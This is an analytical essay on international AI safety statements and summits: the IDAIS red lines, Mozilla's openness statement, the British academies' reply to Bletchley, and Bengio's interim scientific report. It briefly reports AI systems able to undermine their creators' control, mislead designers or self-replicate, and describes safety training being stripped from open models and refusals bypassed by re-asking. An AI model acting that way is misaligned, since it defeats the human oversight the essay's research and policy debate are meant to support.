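In Beijing, the scientists filled the gap they had left at Ditchley by setting five red lines for AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or take actions that unduly increase its power. Nor should any system substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The last red line forbids a system from consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four, because tests for dangerous abilities don't work if the system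 can hide them. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets, so governments would have to restrict trade for the sake of AI safety.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* reported that twenty-four people signed the statement. They included Geoffrey Hinton, China's former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and two people from Chinese companies, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance. Neither man had previously expressed much concern about frontier risks, and the statement did not commit their companies to anything. In May, however, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.

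The Seoul ministers' list of severe risks also overlaps with the red lines on weapons, deception and self-replication, though the scientists may not have been the source. Still, the Beijing statement came out early enough that it could have influenced the summit, and Zhipu's two signatures are the best lead connecting any of the dialogues to a summit result. The signatures don't show whether the dialogue persuaded Zhang Peng or he came because he already agreed.

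The World Economic Forum (2025) later proposed its own behavioural red lines for AI and credited the Beijing statement with exploring a similar concept.

The organisers timed the fourth dialogue to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main AI event, where Premier Li Qiang gave the opening speech. Meeting in the city immediately before the conference, the scientists called for safety assurance from developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found much of this familiar but noted that earlier statements had placed the danger mostly in the future, while this one warned that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' control. The conference published a governance plan that proposed shared safety testing and emergency response, but there is no evidence that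 these proposals came from the dialogue, which had ended only the day before the conference opened.

The fifth group met at the Royal Society in London, well after the New Delhi summit and more than a year before Geneva. The full text of its statement, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), mentions no summit. The signatories warned that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They wanted thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release to be set in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", which is more than companies had accepted in Seoul. They also said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, whereas the Ditchley group had referred only to "leading AI nations".

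The London text presents loss of control, the central fear in Beijing and Shanghai, mainly as a future risk. Its new emphasis on terrorists and criminals may suit rival governments better, because Washington and Beijing can treat both groups as common enemies without first agreeing on whether AI might escape human control.

### How the Venice group judged the summits

In Venice the scientists assessed the AI summits directly in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). The statement opens with a warning about catastrophic risks, then praises what governments had done so far. The scientists wrote that states and developers had committed to basic principles at "two intergovernmental summits", Bletchley and Seoul, and that this showed cooperation was possible despite geopolitical tension. "Thanks to these summits", they continued, states had set up AI safety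 institutes.

The credit is fair for Britain, which launched its institute at Bletchley. Science and Technology Daily's *Global Summit Calls for Working Together for AI Safety* (2023) reported that the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a US institute on the summit's first day. The credit fits China less well, because a coalition of Chinese institutions presented itself as the country's counterpart to these bodies only in February 2025, at the Paris summit.

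The scientists then asked states to fund the institutes properly and to "continue to convene summits". The second request was easy to grant because the Paris summit was already scheduled. Their harder requests came under the statement that "states must go further". They wanted each country first to create an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents, and these authorities then to agree on a global contingency plan. In the longer term, they wanted an international regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe.

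The group proposed a permanent international body to bring the national authorities together and make sure that states adopt minimum measures such as model registration and tripwires. The scientists valued the summits as a beginning, but a summit cannot easily do this work because each host starts again with its own agenda.

In Seoul, ministers had planned to identify thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit. The Venice group proposed "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing, while states could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case before a model above them was trained further or deployed. The proposal was public by 16 September 2024, nearly five months before the Paris summit, but the host left thresholds out of its draft.

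Futurism criticised the Venice statement as detailed about remedies but "relatively vague" about the risks. That is true of the text alone, but it refers readers to the Beijing red lines for specifics. In a New York Times report republished by Portside's *Sunday Science*, Gillian Hadfield, a signatory, explained the need for emergency plans by asking "who are you going to call?" if a model began to improve itself autonomously.

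### Distance from the people who decide

A professor who signs one of these statements cannot commit the US or Chinese government to anything. Guest and colleagues advised organisers to make this clear to participants, because trust suffers when a participant's institution later acts against the views they expressed. Signatories also might not push for every demand they sign. Concordia AI noted that HongJiang Zhang signed two statements asking for a third of research budgets to go to safety, but suggested 10 or 15% two weeks after the second. Ya-Qin Zhang also publicly asked for less than a third.

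Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer government connections than Americans, citing the Beijing Academy of AI, which receives central and city government money. Participants with such connections can carry a message to officials, but they may be less free to speak, and their foreign colleagues have to guess whether they are hearing a personal opinion. Soviet scientists were in a similar position at the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings on nuclear weapons.

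Contact can also do harm. Critics at home may accuse participants of helping an adversary, officials may resent amateur diplomacy, and researchers may let slip how to build more powerful systems. The three writers recommended inviting people from other countries and keeping military subjects and technical details out of the discussion.

The scientists described dialogues as a "stepping stone" that builds trust and shared understanding before governments negotiate, and pointed to networks of experts that seem to have helped with nuclear arms control. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the scientists also met senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai and presented the Venice text to a group of policymakers. The Financial Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, saw the officials' presence in Beijing as a sign of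 "tacit official endorsement". The organisers describe no comparable briefing for senior American officials, and none of the five dialogues took place in the United States.

Ya-Qin Zhang made the strongest claim for the dialogues' influence in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the press release for the Venice dialogue, where he said that many governments, "including China", had used the statements in forming policy. He is well placed to know, but he is also a convener of the dialogues, and he did not name any policy.

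Xi Jinping has since raised the risk of losing control of AI, in a speech at the World AI Conference in 2026. DigiChina's *Forum* describes this as his first known mention of the risk. According to the same analysis, he probably did not mean what safety researchers mean by it. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal took a broader view of human control, which included preserving people's own judgement in a world full of AI.

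## The openness statement and the British academies' response to Bletchley

While the Ditchley Park group called for registration and shutdown rules, other researchers worried that such rules would leave too much power with a few companies. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published in late October 2023, rejected the idea that AI is safest when its developers keep tight control of it. More than 1,800 people signed it. After the Bletchley Park summit, Britain's four national academies published a milder criticism, asking for attention to AI's present harms as well as to existential risk.

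Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, coordinated the openness statement with Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics. Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, and Camille François of Columbia explained their reasons on 7 November in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023). They thought the public debate offered only "unbridled optimism, or existential fear", and that some people were using the fear to propose rules that would shut down open-source AI. They disliked the summit's focus on self-regulation by companies and its hints about licensing large language models, because they expected licences to favour the biggest developers. They preferred President Biden's executive order, issued the same week as the summit, which told the US Commerce Department to collect views on both the risks and the benefits of open models.

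### A modest claim in strong language

The signatories began by acknowledging that malicious people can abuse openly available models and that developers without the right skills can deploy them badly. But they said that both things also happen with proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control is "the only path" to protecting society from large-scale harm. They also feared that governments in a hurry would choose the wrong kind of regulation and concentrate power in a few companies.

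They wanted investment in open source and open science, for three purposes:

1. Independent researchers would come to understand AI's abilities and harms sooner, by working together and sharing what they know.
2. The public could hold developers to account, and regulators would get tools for monitoring large AI systems.
3. New companies that want to build responsible AI would find it easier to start.

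The first two aims can be met without publishing a model, because a company can let outsiders examine a closed model under supervision. The later version of the consensus paper on extreme risks called for this kind of access for auditors. Supervised access would not meet the third aim, because a start-up needs a model that it can download and adapt, or at least one that the original developer cannot take away.

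The openness statement's central claim is also easier to defend than its tone suggests, because hardly anyone had argued that proprietary control was the only path to safety. The consensus paper, the main opposing text that autumn, proposed that governments be ready to license exceptionally capable future systems, but it also called for audits and legal liability. A researcher could have signed both without contradiction, but none of the paper's authors is among the statement's first 82 signatories.

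The signatories admitted that they held different views on how developers should manage and release open models. They therefore had no common answer to the hardest question, whether a developer should publish a model that would substantially help an attacker. They also named no law, threshold or budget. This vagueness made the statement easy to sign but left officials with nothing to negotiate. Governments had nearly settled the Bletchley Declaration by then, so the statement could affect only how people talked about the summit.

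### The signatories and their interests

By 7 November more than 1,500 people had signed the statement, and the total eventually reached 1,821. Mozilla describes them as scientists, policymakers, engineers, activists, entrepreneurs, educators and journalists, so the number measures the campaign's reach and is weak evidence of what scientists in general believed.

The first 82 signatories include Deborah Raji of Berkeley, who studies how to audit algorithms; the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan; and the sociologist Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study. Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League had a place at Bletchley, also signed. Two signatories worked at Mila, the Montreal institute of Yoshua Bengio, the consensus paper's lead author.

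Other signatories worked for companies that depended on open models. Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau were at Meta, which published the Llama models. Three signatories were from the French developer Mistral, including its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and two were from Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. Anjney Midha was at the investment firm a16z. Eight of the 82 signatories worked for Mozilla or held one of its fellowships, and Mozilla was building its own AI company.

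The coalition was united mainly by what it opposed, because its members had different interests. Academics wanted models they could take apart, while civil liberties groups distrusted large technology companies, a group that included Meta. Many signatories had no commercial interest, and having one does not make an argument wrong. LeCun expressed the shared fear most starkly. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reports that he told Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell on Twitter that regulating open research could leave a few companies in control of AI, an outcome he considered the most dangerous of all.

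In *AI Insight Forum*, a submission to the US Senate the day after his article, Surman (2023) warned that many companies and others on his own side of the debate used talk of openness "as a facade" to advance their own interests. He wanted liability law to distinguish a small non-profit research group from a large company that releases open models as part of its business strategy. People from both kinds of organization had signed the openness statement.

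### Does scrutiny make AI safer?

The argument comes from software, where strangers can read published code, find a flaw and propose a repair, and everyone who installs the repair is safer. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) applied the same reasoning to AI. Researchers who have a model's parameters can study its inner workings and use what they learn to control its answers. Evaluators need the probabilities behind a model's output to calculate some standard measures of accuracy, and some closed services do not reveal them. The paper also cited a point from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that attackers often get security tools whether or not anyone publishes them, so publication mostly helps defenders.

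Surman gave the senators the example of researchers who had used open models to develop a method for testing the safety filters of language models. The method also exposed a weakness in popular proprietary chatbots. This was a benefit of openness, since the companies learned of a weakness they had missed, but anyone who wanted to attack the chatbots could learn of it too.

The comparison with software also fails when a flaw needs fixing, because an unwanted ability in a model can't be removed by correcting a single line of code. Even if the developer publishes a safer version, a criminal who has downloaded the old one has good reason to keep it. Surman and François pointed out that open source had already caught critical bugs, but those bugs were in the ordinary software that developers use to build and run AI.

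In Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*, thirty economists, including David Autor and Claudia Goldin, later drew a distinction that the 2023 signatories had missed, between the safety of honest developers' products and the prevention of misuse by malicious people. They judged that openness generally helps with the first and acknowledged a "vigorous debate" about the second. The 2023 statement's closing line, that openness is "an antidote, not a poison", is plausible for product safety but doubtful for preventing misuse.

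### The recall problem

Nobody can take back a model after publication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this as a distinctive risk of open models, along with the ease of removing their safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments on removing safeguards. One team undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. Another did similar damage to a model's safeguards by training it on about a hundred examples. A company that keeps its model closed can watch for misuse, ban users and improve the safeguards, but it loses all three options if it publishes the parameters.

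Supporters of open models have three main replies, one of which is that closed models are not safe either. Researchers have stripped the protections from a closed model through its developer's customisation service, although the developer can close that route the next day.

Another reply is that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. In July 2026, 32 companies and industry organisations, including Mozilla, Meta, Hugging Face and OpenAI, made this case in a joint letter, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They conceded that developers cannot control models once they are published and that modified copies are hard to trace. The point about defenders is correct, but it is a better argument for giving them early access than for giving everybody access at once.

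The last reply, and the best of the three, is that open models prevent a mass concentration of power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that this is the clearest argument for them, as *Media Monitor* (2026) reports. The recall problem does not refute this argument, because a world in which three or four companies control the most useful technology is also hard to reverse. Governments therefore have to weigh one lasting harm against another.

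### What the evidence showed by 2026

In 2023 both sides were arguing mostly about the future, because open models were not good enough to be very dangerous. That is no longer true. In the summer of 2026, two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American centre CAISI, measured how far open models trail closed ones. Both tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also covers DeepSeek's V4-Pro. They compared these with closed models from Anthropic (Opus) and OpenAI (GPT).

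| Test | Open model | Closed model with similar results | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI: short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI: attack on a simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI: hacking abilities | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI: overall abilities | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

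For most of 2025 the British institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking. The simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no defenders, however. The open models' safeguards barely slowed the testers. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. The open models were also cheaper to run. An attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

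These measurements cover what models can do, not actual attacks. AISI also cautions that the hacking results can't be used to judge other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Still, they give the recall problem a timescale. When a closed model gains a new hacking skill, defenders have perhaps half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar skill but without the same protections.

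*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws. It beat two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on a test of exploiting the flaws. Z.ai, which had signed the Seoul safety commitments in 2024 under its old name, Zhipu AI, gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first and published the parameters after two weeks of safety evaluation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* judged that the release lent credibility to both sides of the argument. The delay is evidence that an open developer can act carefully, but two weeks is a short time to prepare for a permanent release, and in September Anthropic, which sells closed models, described GLM-5.3 as a major cyberattack risk. OpenAI took both positions within a month. It signed the July letter,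 and in August its president warned about open models with hacking skills close to the best available.

The openness statement's argument about competition seems to have held up better than its argument about scrutiny. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open parameters, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Seven of the eight were Chinese. But "open" usually means only that people can download the parameters, which limits scrutiny. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the account of the training data that the usual definition of open source requires. Outsiders can run and alter these models, but cannot fully check how the developers made them.

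Governments have mostly left open models alone. In the week of Bletchley, Biden ordered evidence-gathering that led to a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor open models and act later. Raffi Krikorian, who signed the 2023 statement and is now Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote in September 2026 that Washington had recently debated a ban and decided against it. A ban in one country would have limited effect anyway. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open models are Chinese, and he would rather the United States developed safer ones of its own.

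Some researchers now want to decide model by model whether to release openly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers according to concrete safety tests, and holding back any model that fails. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open models as a shared international concern. It recommends, among other things, retraining a model for harm before release to find out the worst that others could do with it. Neither position conflicts with the 2023 statement, whose signatories never demanded that developers publish everything. But the signatories left open the hard question of whether some models should stay closed, and *Beyond the Binary* says that some should.

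### From the statement to the Paris summit

The statement had an unusual number of French supporters, with at least seven of the first 82 signatories working for French companies or institutions. They included Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister for digital affairs; Cédric O, a former digital minister who had moved to Mistral; and Bruno Sportisse of Inria, the national computer science institute. Anne Bouverot of the École Normale Supérieure also signed, and went on to organise the Paris summit as President Macron's envoy. No other group that published before Bletchley had such good connections to a future summit host.

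In November 2024 Mozilla and Columbia brought more than 45 experts to San Francisco for a meeting on openness and safety, which France recognised as an official event leading up to its summit. In *IGP and Mozilla Host Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety*, François, Bdeir and Péran (2024) promised that the results would "directly shape the agenda and actions for the Summit". The proceedings list twenty authors, seven of whom had been among the first 82 signatories of the openness statement. They state more cautiously that the meeting's research agenda "informed relevant parts" of the summit, without naming the parts.

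One easily traced result is ROOST, a new organisation that makes free, open-source tools for detecting child sexual abuse material. Columbia's Institute of Global Politics incubated it, and it launched at the Paris summit. The San Francisco meeting had spent one of its five sessions on open tools for AI safety and another on content filters. The governments' statement in Paris also called for AI to be open and warned against market concentration, but the link there is weaker, since the French government could easily have written those words without Mozilla's help.

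The largest open AI project at the summit was Current AI, a foundation that launched with $400 million from the French government, other governments, philanthropies and companies such as Google. It pays for public datasets, open-source tools and ways of holding AI developers to account, which are close to the three aims of the 2023 statement. Ayah Bdeir, who signed the statement for Mozilla and ran its AI strategy, now heads the foundation.

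Current AI's launch announcement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), names Martin Tisné as founder and lists neither Bdeir nor Mozilla among the partners and supporters. Bdeir's later appointment shows that the foundation recruited from the openness movement, but not that the movement created it. Of the eleven business leaders who backed the launch, only Mensch of Mistral was among the first 82 signatories. Fortune (2025) reported that the business leaders called in their own letter for public datasets and for incentives to develop small AI models. This would suit companies that could not afford the largest models.

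Macron gave an openly national reason for the foundation, saying it would contribute to "developing our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe" and to diversifying the market. France had Mistral, a promising developer of open models, but no company the size of OpenAI or Google, so openness was good industrial policy regardless of its effect on safety.

The foundation's spending fits the industrial explanation less well. Its first grants, worth $3.2 million, went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. They paid for work such as datasets in more than 50 African languages and tools for auditing AI. In India the foundation helped build a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 languages without an internet connection. It also worked with ten organisations, including Mozilla and Hugging Face,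 to assemble an open-source chatbot in seven weeks. A government that wanted only to help Mistral would probably not have started with these projects. France also contributed only €100 million, about a thousandth of the private AI investment Macron announced for the country during the summit.

France most likely supported open AI because it served French interests, and it would probably have done so even if nobody had written a statement in 2023. Mozilla, Columbia and their allies then supplied people, a research agenda and at least one finished project. They achieved more in Paris than the other Bletchley-week groups because France already wanted what they were offering.

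### The academies' answer to Bletchley

The Academy of Medical Sciences, the British Academy, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Royal Society issued *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* after the summit had finished. They called for systems to deal with AI's immediate effects on people's lives and livelihoods as well as with "longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk". They accepted that the long-term risks were important, but argued that near-term risks could erode public trust and so slow the adoption of useful technology in healthcare, public services and the wider economy.

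The academies also politely objected to treating AI as a purely technical subject. They wanted people from the humanities, social sciences and medicine to help decide how to govern it, and the public to take part "from the outset". This was a substantial criticism of a small summit on frontier AI. They still welcomed the summit's progress and offered experts to help future summits watch for new risks.

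Surman and François had written far more harshly about the same summit, probably largely because the academies were closer to the government. The Royal Society and the British Academy had helped with the government's preparations, and the Royal Society attended the summit. Academies that advise the government have good reason to keep its goodwill. Mozilla's coalition had fewer ties to the British hosts and risked less by being blunt.

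Both groups wanted governments to deal with current and future harms together and to involve more people, but they differed on who those people should be. The openness statement called for wider access to the technology, so that researchers and small companies could examine it and build on it. The academies wanted a wider discussion about how to govern it, and they did not mention open models. Their approach avoids the recall problem, because a government can consult sociologists and patients without anyone publishing a dangerous model. But it also leaves the companies in control of the technology, which was the main thing the openness campaigners wanted to change.

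The academies' requests were too general for anyone to check whether they were met. They supported "comprehensive AI safety standards" without saying what the standards should contain or who should enforce them. The Paris summit gave much more attention to jobs, healthcare and public services, as the academies had wanted, but France had its own reasons for broadening the subject, and no known document connects the change to the academies.

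## The interim scientific report written for the Seoul summit

Unlike the academies and the openness campaigners, who addressed governments from outside, Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments on commission. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked him to chair an assessment of the evidence on advanced AI. Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim version, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which came out on 17 May, four days before the Seoul summit opened.

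### How a summit came to commission science

Rishi Sunak made the proposal public in his Royal Society speech on 26 October 2023, ten days after the date on the draft papers in which his officials had described it. He wanted the countries and organisations attending Bletchley to nominate a global panel of experts to publish a "State of AI Science" report. He took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. A week later, Sunak (2023) announced in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that "the whole international community" had agreed. The agreement covered 29 countries and the European Union.

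The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) set out the terms the same day. The experts would review the latest research on frontier AI, but would not do new studies or recommend policies or regulations. They had to publish before the next summit, and Britain would supply the secretariat. These limits made the proposal easy to accept, because a government could support a literature review without promising to act on it.

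Bengio was an obvious choice as chair. He sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board and advised the Canadian and British governments, as The Logic reported in *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*. But nine days before his appointment, he and his co-authors had published the consensus paper, which proposed licensing, so Britain was giving an advocate control of a neutral document. The ban on recommendations reduced the risk of bias. His opinions could still affect which evidence the report included and emphasized, but he could not use it to make demands.

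### Who wrote it and who had the last word

The UK government published the rules on 1 February 2024 in its *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They gave Bengio the final decision on the scope, writers and wording. He appointed 16 writers, led by Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, and 26 senior advisers. The secretariat was based in Britain's AI Safety Institute and included one member from Bengio's institute, Mila.

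Bengio recruited people who had signed rival statements published before the Bletchley summit the previous autumn. Three of his advisers, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, had signed the Ditchley Park statement. Two other advisers, Arvind Narayanan and Alondra Nelson, had signed Mozilla's statement on openness, as had Deborah Raji, one of the report's writers.

Governments contributed through the Expert Advisory Panel, to which thirty countries, the EU and the UN each nominated one member. Many were academics, but the United States chose an official from its Commerce Department, France one from its enterprise directorate, and the United Arab Emirates one from its prime minister's office. Members are also responsible for promoting the findings at home, according to the panel's membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*.

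The review worked as follows:

1. The panel advised Bengio on the scope, and the writers produced a draft.
2. Panel members commented on the draft. The rules required at least two meetings for each report.
3. The secretariat collected the comments and coordinated the changes.
4. Bengio and the secretariat looked for a consensus. Where they found none, Bengio decided.
5. The panel received a near-final version, and any member who still disagreed could have the objection printed.

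According to the executive summary, the independent experts "collectively" had full discretion over the content, but the rules give one person the final say. Bengio wrote in his foreword that the British government had agreed to complete independence for the scientists, and no known evidence contradicts him. The secretariat still had some influence, because it advised him on whom to appoint and how to make the text suitable for policymakers.

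### The climate panel as a model

According to the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the IPCC's practices helped to inspire the rules. Like the IPCC's reports, the interim report summarises existing research for governments and avoids prescribing policy. The main difference is who approves the text. Scientists write the IPCC's long reports, but government representatives then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*.

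| | Climate panel | Interim AI report |
|---|---|---|
| Countries taking part | 195 | 30 |
| Final decision on wording | Governments, for the summary | The chair |
| Unresolved objections | Governments negotiate the line | Panel members can publish their dissent |
| Evidence | Peer-reviewed research | Published sources of high quality, whether or not peer-reviewed |
| Time needed | Usually five to seven years | About six months |

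Line-by-line approval gives governments a stake in the result, and a minister can hardly dispute a finding that the ministry's own delegate accepted. Pouget and colleagues credit this political support with bringing the IPCC's findings directly into national and international policies. They also value the negotiation itself, because officials who take part go on to work on the same subject elsewhere.

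Seeking government approval takes time and sometimes makes a report less candid. Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. The risk is greatest where the evidence is uncertain, as in judging how likely a future scenario is, and much of the debate about AI concerns such judgements. In the Bletchley Declaration, for example, governments had softened the draft's warning about human control. Bengio's interim report, which needed nobody's approval, defined loss of control as a situation in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even when they are clearly causing harm.

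The AI report contains no commitment from governments. Its opening pages carry a disclaimer that the contents do not represent the views of the chair or of the governments that supported it. A government can therefore nominate an expert and welcome the report while ignoring all of its findings.

UNSCEAR, the UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation, is a closer parallel than the IPCC. Governments give it data and review its drafts, but they do not approve the text. It has only 31 member countries, almost the same number as Bengio's panel. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this model would suit AI at the UN, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic benefits and safety standards. AI changes quickly, and countries compete over it.

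The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise between the two models for a planned UN panel. An advisory council could amend the wording by a two-thirds majority, so no single member could veto a sentence, although a large bloc could still remove one.

### What the experts found in May 2024

The interim report covered only general-purpose AI at least as capable as the best models of the day, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3. It left out narrow AI, which does one task or a few similar ones, although narrow systems already affected hiring and medical treatment. It also left out autonomous weapons, because other international bodies were discussing them.

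The experts found that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, while algorithms were becoming 1.5 to 3 times more efficient. Together these rates imply that effective computing power was growing sixfold to twelvefold a year, consistent with the tenfold growth in the consensus paper. Both documents also gave the same estimate of how much larger a training run big technology companies could afford. But the interim report included several pages on what might prevent such growth, including shortages of training data, chips and electricity. The consensus paper was written to argue for action, and these doubts would have weakened its case.

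The report's most important finding on safety was that developers understood little about how their own models worked. They relied mostly on spot checks, which can miss hazards, and outside auditors often could not get the access they needed. No existing technique could give a quantitative guarantee that a model was safe.

The interim report sorted the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses, and described how strong the evidence was for each. Scams, fake sexual images and biased decisions were already well documented. For biological weapons, the few available studies found no clear evidence that AI helped attackers more than the internet did, but the report warned that hardly anyone had assessed larger future threats. Many economists expected new jobs to offset job losses, perhaps completely.

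Governments could find support in the interim report for acting or for waiting, whichever they preferred. This is a fair result for a neutral review, but it limits what the review can achieve on its own.

### Recording disagreement

Unlike the consensus paper, the interim report included the disagreements among the experts who wrote it. The most important was about the pace of progress. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely.

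The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI traced this dispute to disagreement about how to interpret past progress. Larger models trained on more data had kept scoring better on tests, and some researchers took the scores as evidence of real gains in understanding and reasoning. They expected that much more computing power, with perhaps a few moderate new ideas, could produce AI at or above human level on most mental tasks. Sceptics replied that the models still lacked essential parts of intelligence, such as causal reasoning and the ability to generalise from a few examples. If so, making models bigger would not be enough, and progress would depend on conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and could take many years to apply.

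The interim report also pointed out that the two views were partly compatible, since models could be worse at reasoning than most people and still improve with every generation. This is more useful to a minister than a list of opinions, because it suggests watching whether reasoning keeps improving as models grow. If it does, the sceptics' case gets weaker.

The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI described broad agreement among experts that existing AI was not capable enough to cause a loss of control, but no agreement on how plausible this was in future, when it might happen or how hard it would be to prevent. According to the report, people often judge such risks differently because they have different expectations of how fast AI will improve, how society will respond to the dangers and how well those responses will work.

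The weakness of this method is that "some experts" could mean half the field or three people. The executive summary gave no shares or probabilities for either dispute, so readers could not tell whether experts were widely divided or only a few dissented. Bengio partly acknowledged the problem in a closing note, promising that the next edition would be more explicit about how convincing particular studies were.

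The report includes objections from only one panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, and they fill less than a page. He found the tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would pay less attention if the outlook seemed bleak no matter what they did. He also asked for future editions to cover AI's effects on education and democracy, assessments of its impact on human rights, and the range of possible regulation. The other 31 members may have been satisfied, or may have thought an interim version was not worth a public objection.

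### Its reception in Seoul

According to the UK government's programme, ministers would use the report in their first session to discuss emerging risks, ways to reduce them and plans for the final version. The programme described the participants as representatives of the 30 countries, the EU and the UN that were taking part in the report, so membership of the report's panel in effect determined who was invited. The hosts invited China only to this part of the summit, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*.

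The Seoul texts recognised the report in three different ways:

- National leaders gave it the warmest welcome. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they intended to use assessments such as this one "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate".
- Ministers were cooler. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they wrote that they "note the publication" of the interim report. They also resolved to work together on "future evidence-based reports on AI risk" and looked forward to the final version.
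- The leaders' main declaration, issued by the AI Seoul Summit (2024), does not mention the report at all. It only welcomes the Statement of Intent, which is annexed to it.

In diplomacy, "noting" a document acknowledges that it exists without endorsing its contents. The ministers' resolve to continue mattered more, because the original commission had covered only one report in two versions. Every country on the panel except Brazil, China and Ireland signed the ministers' text.

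It is harder to show that the findings changed what governments agreed. The final Seoul texts had reached EU member states four days before the report came out. However, panel members had seen a near-final version of the report earlier, and one of them, Juha Heikkilä, worked for the Commission's digital department. Officials could have used the findings while still negotiating. The ministers did call for more data on the risks from autonomous AI, which fits the report's emphasis on gaps in the evidence, but many other people were asking for the same thing.

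The report shared press attention with the consensus paper, which its own chair had co-written. The *Science* version of that paper came out three days after the report. The next morning, Landi (2024) devoted most of an Independent article, *World leaders need to ‘get serious’ about AI, experts warn*, to the paper's demands and turned to the interim report only towards the end. A call for strict regulation makes a better headline than a careful account of uncertainties. The report mattered more at the summit itself, where it was on the ministers' programme.

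### What the deadline cost

The interim report appeared six months after it was commissioned, but Britain announced the panel and the rules only on 1 February, fifteen weeks before publication. In that time the panel had to comment on the scope and on a full draft, and the writers had to respond.

Bengio wrote in his closing note that the short schedule had left many important issues "unaddressed or only covered briefly". He named the environment and the "AI divide", the gap between the few countries that develop advanced AI and everyone else. The report also gives lack of time as the reason for concentrating on general-purpose AI. But the British government had wanted a narrow scope from the start, so a later deadline might not have changed it much.

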